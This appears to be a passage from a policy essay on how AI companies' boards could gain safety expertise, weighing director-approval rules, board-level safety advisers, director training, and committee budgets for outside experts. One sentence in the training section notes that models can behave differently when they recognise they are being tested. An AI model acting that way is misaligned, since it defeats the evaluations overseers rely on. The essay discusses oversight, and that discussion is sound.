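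Requiring approval in advance, as the European Central Bank does for some bank directors, would keep out more unqualified people than a notice system would. But it would also let officials block an appointment by doing nothing. A notice system currently seems the better choice in the United States, because a safety expert who depends on the White House for a board seat is no more independent than one who depends on the chief executive.

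### Advisers, training and a budget for outside experts

A company could instead hire a safety adviser who reports to the board and not to the chief executive. The adviser would not take on a director's legal duties, so more people might accept the job. The adviser would also have no vote, but one vote on a board of nine seldom decides anything, and the loss of a director's other rights may matter more. A Delaware director can inspect the company's records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, and can go to court if managers refuse. An adviser sees what the contract allows, leaves when the directors want to talk privately, and has no right to record a dissent in the minutes. The access and removal parts of the model clause could also apply to an adviser, since without them the company could let a troublesome adviser's contract expire.

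Training every director would cost very little for a company that spends billions on computing. It would also help an expert on the board persuade colleagues, who would already know that models can behave differently in tests. But after two days of training, a director probably could not judge how well management checks whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. Managers might also choose the trainers, and could pick ones who made the company's own methods look standard.

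The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a good precedent for giving a board committee a budget for outside experts. It lets audit committees hire their own advisers and makes the company pay for them. A safety committee with the same right could hire a biologist to examine one model and a security firm to attack the next. But outside experts usually answer the question they are given and then leave, and they have no vote on how the board responds. A consultant who hopes for more work may also avoid an unwelcome conclusion, even when hired by the committee rather than by management.

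The budget would work best alongside an expert director, who would know what to ask and could use the money for subjects outside their own field. Lawmakers who could get only one of the two would find the budget easier to enforce, because a regulator can check a sum of money more easily than a person's judgment. However, a complacent committee could easily leave the money unspent.
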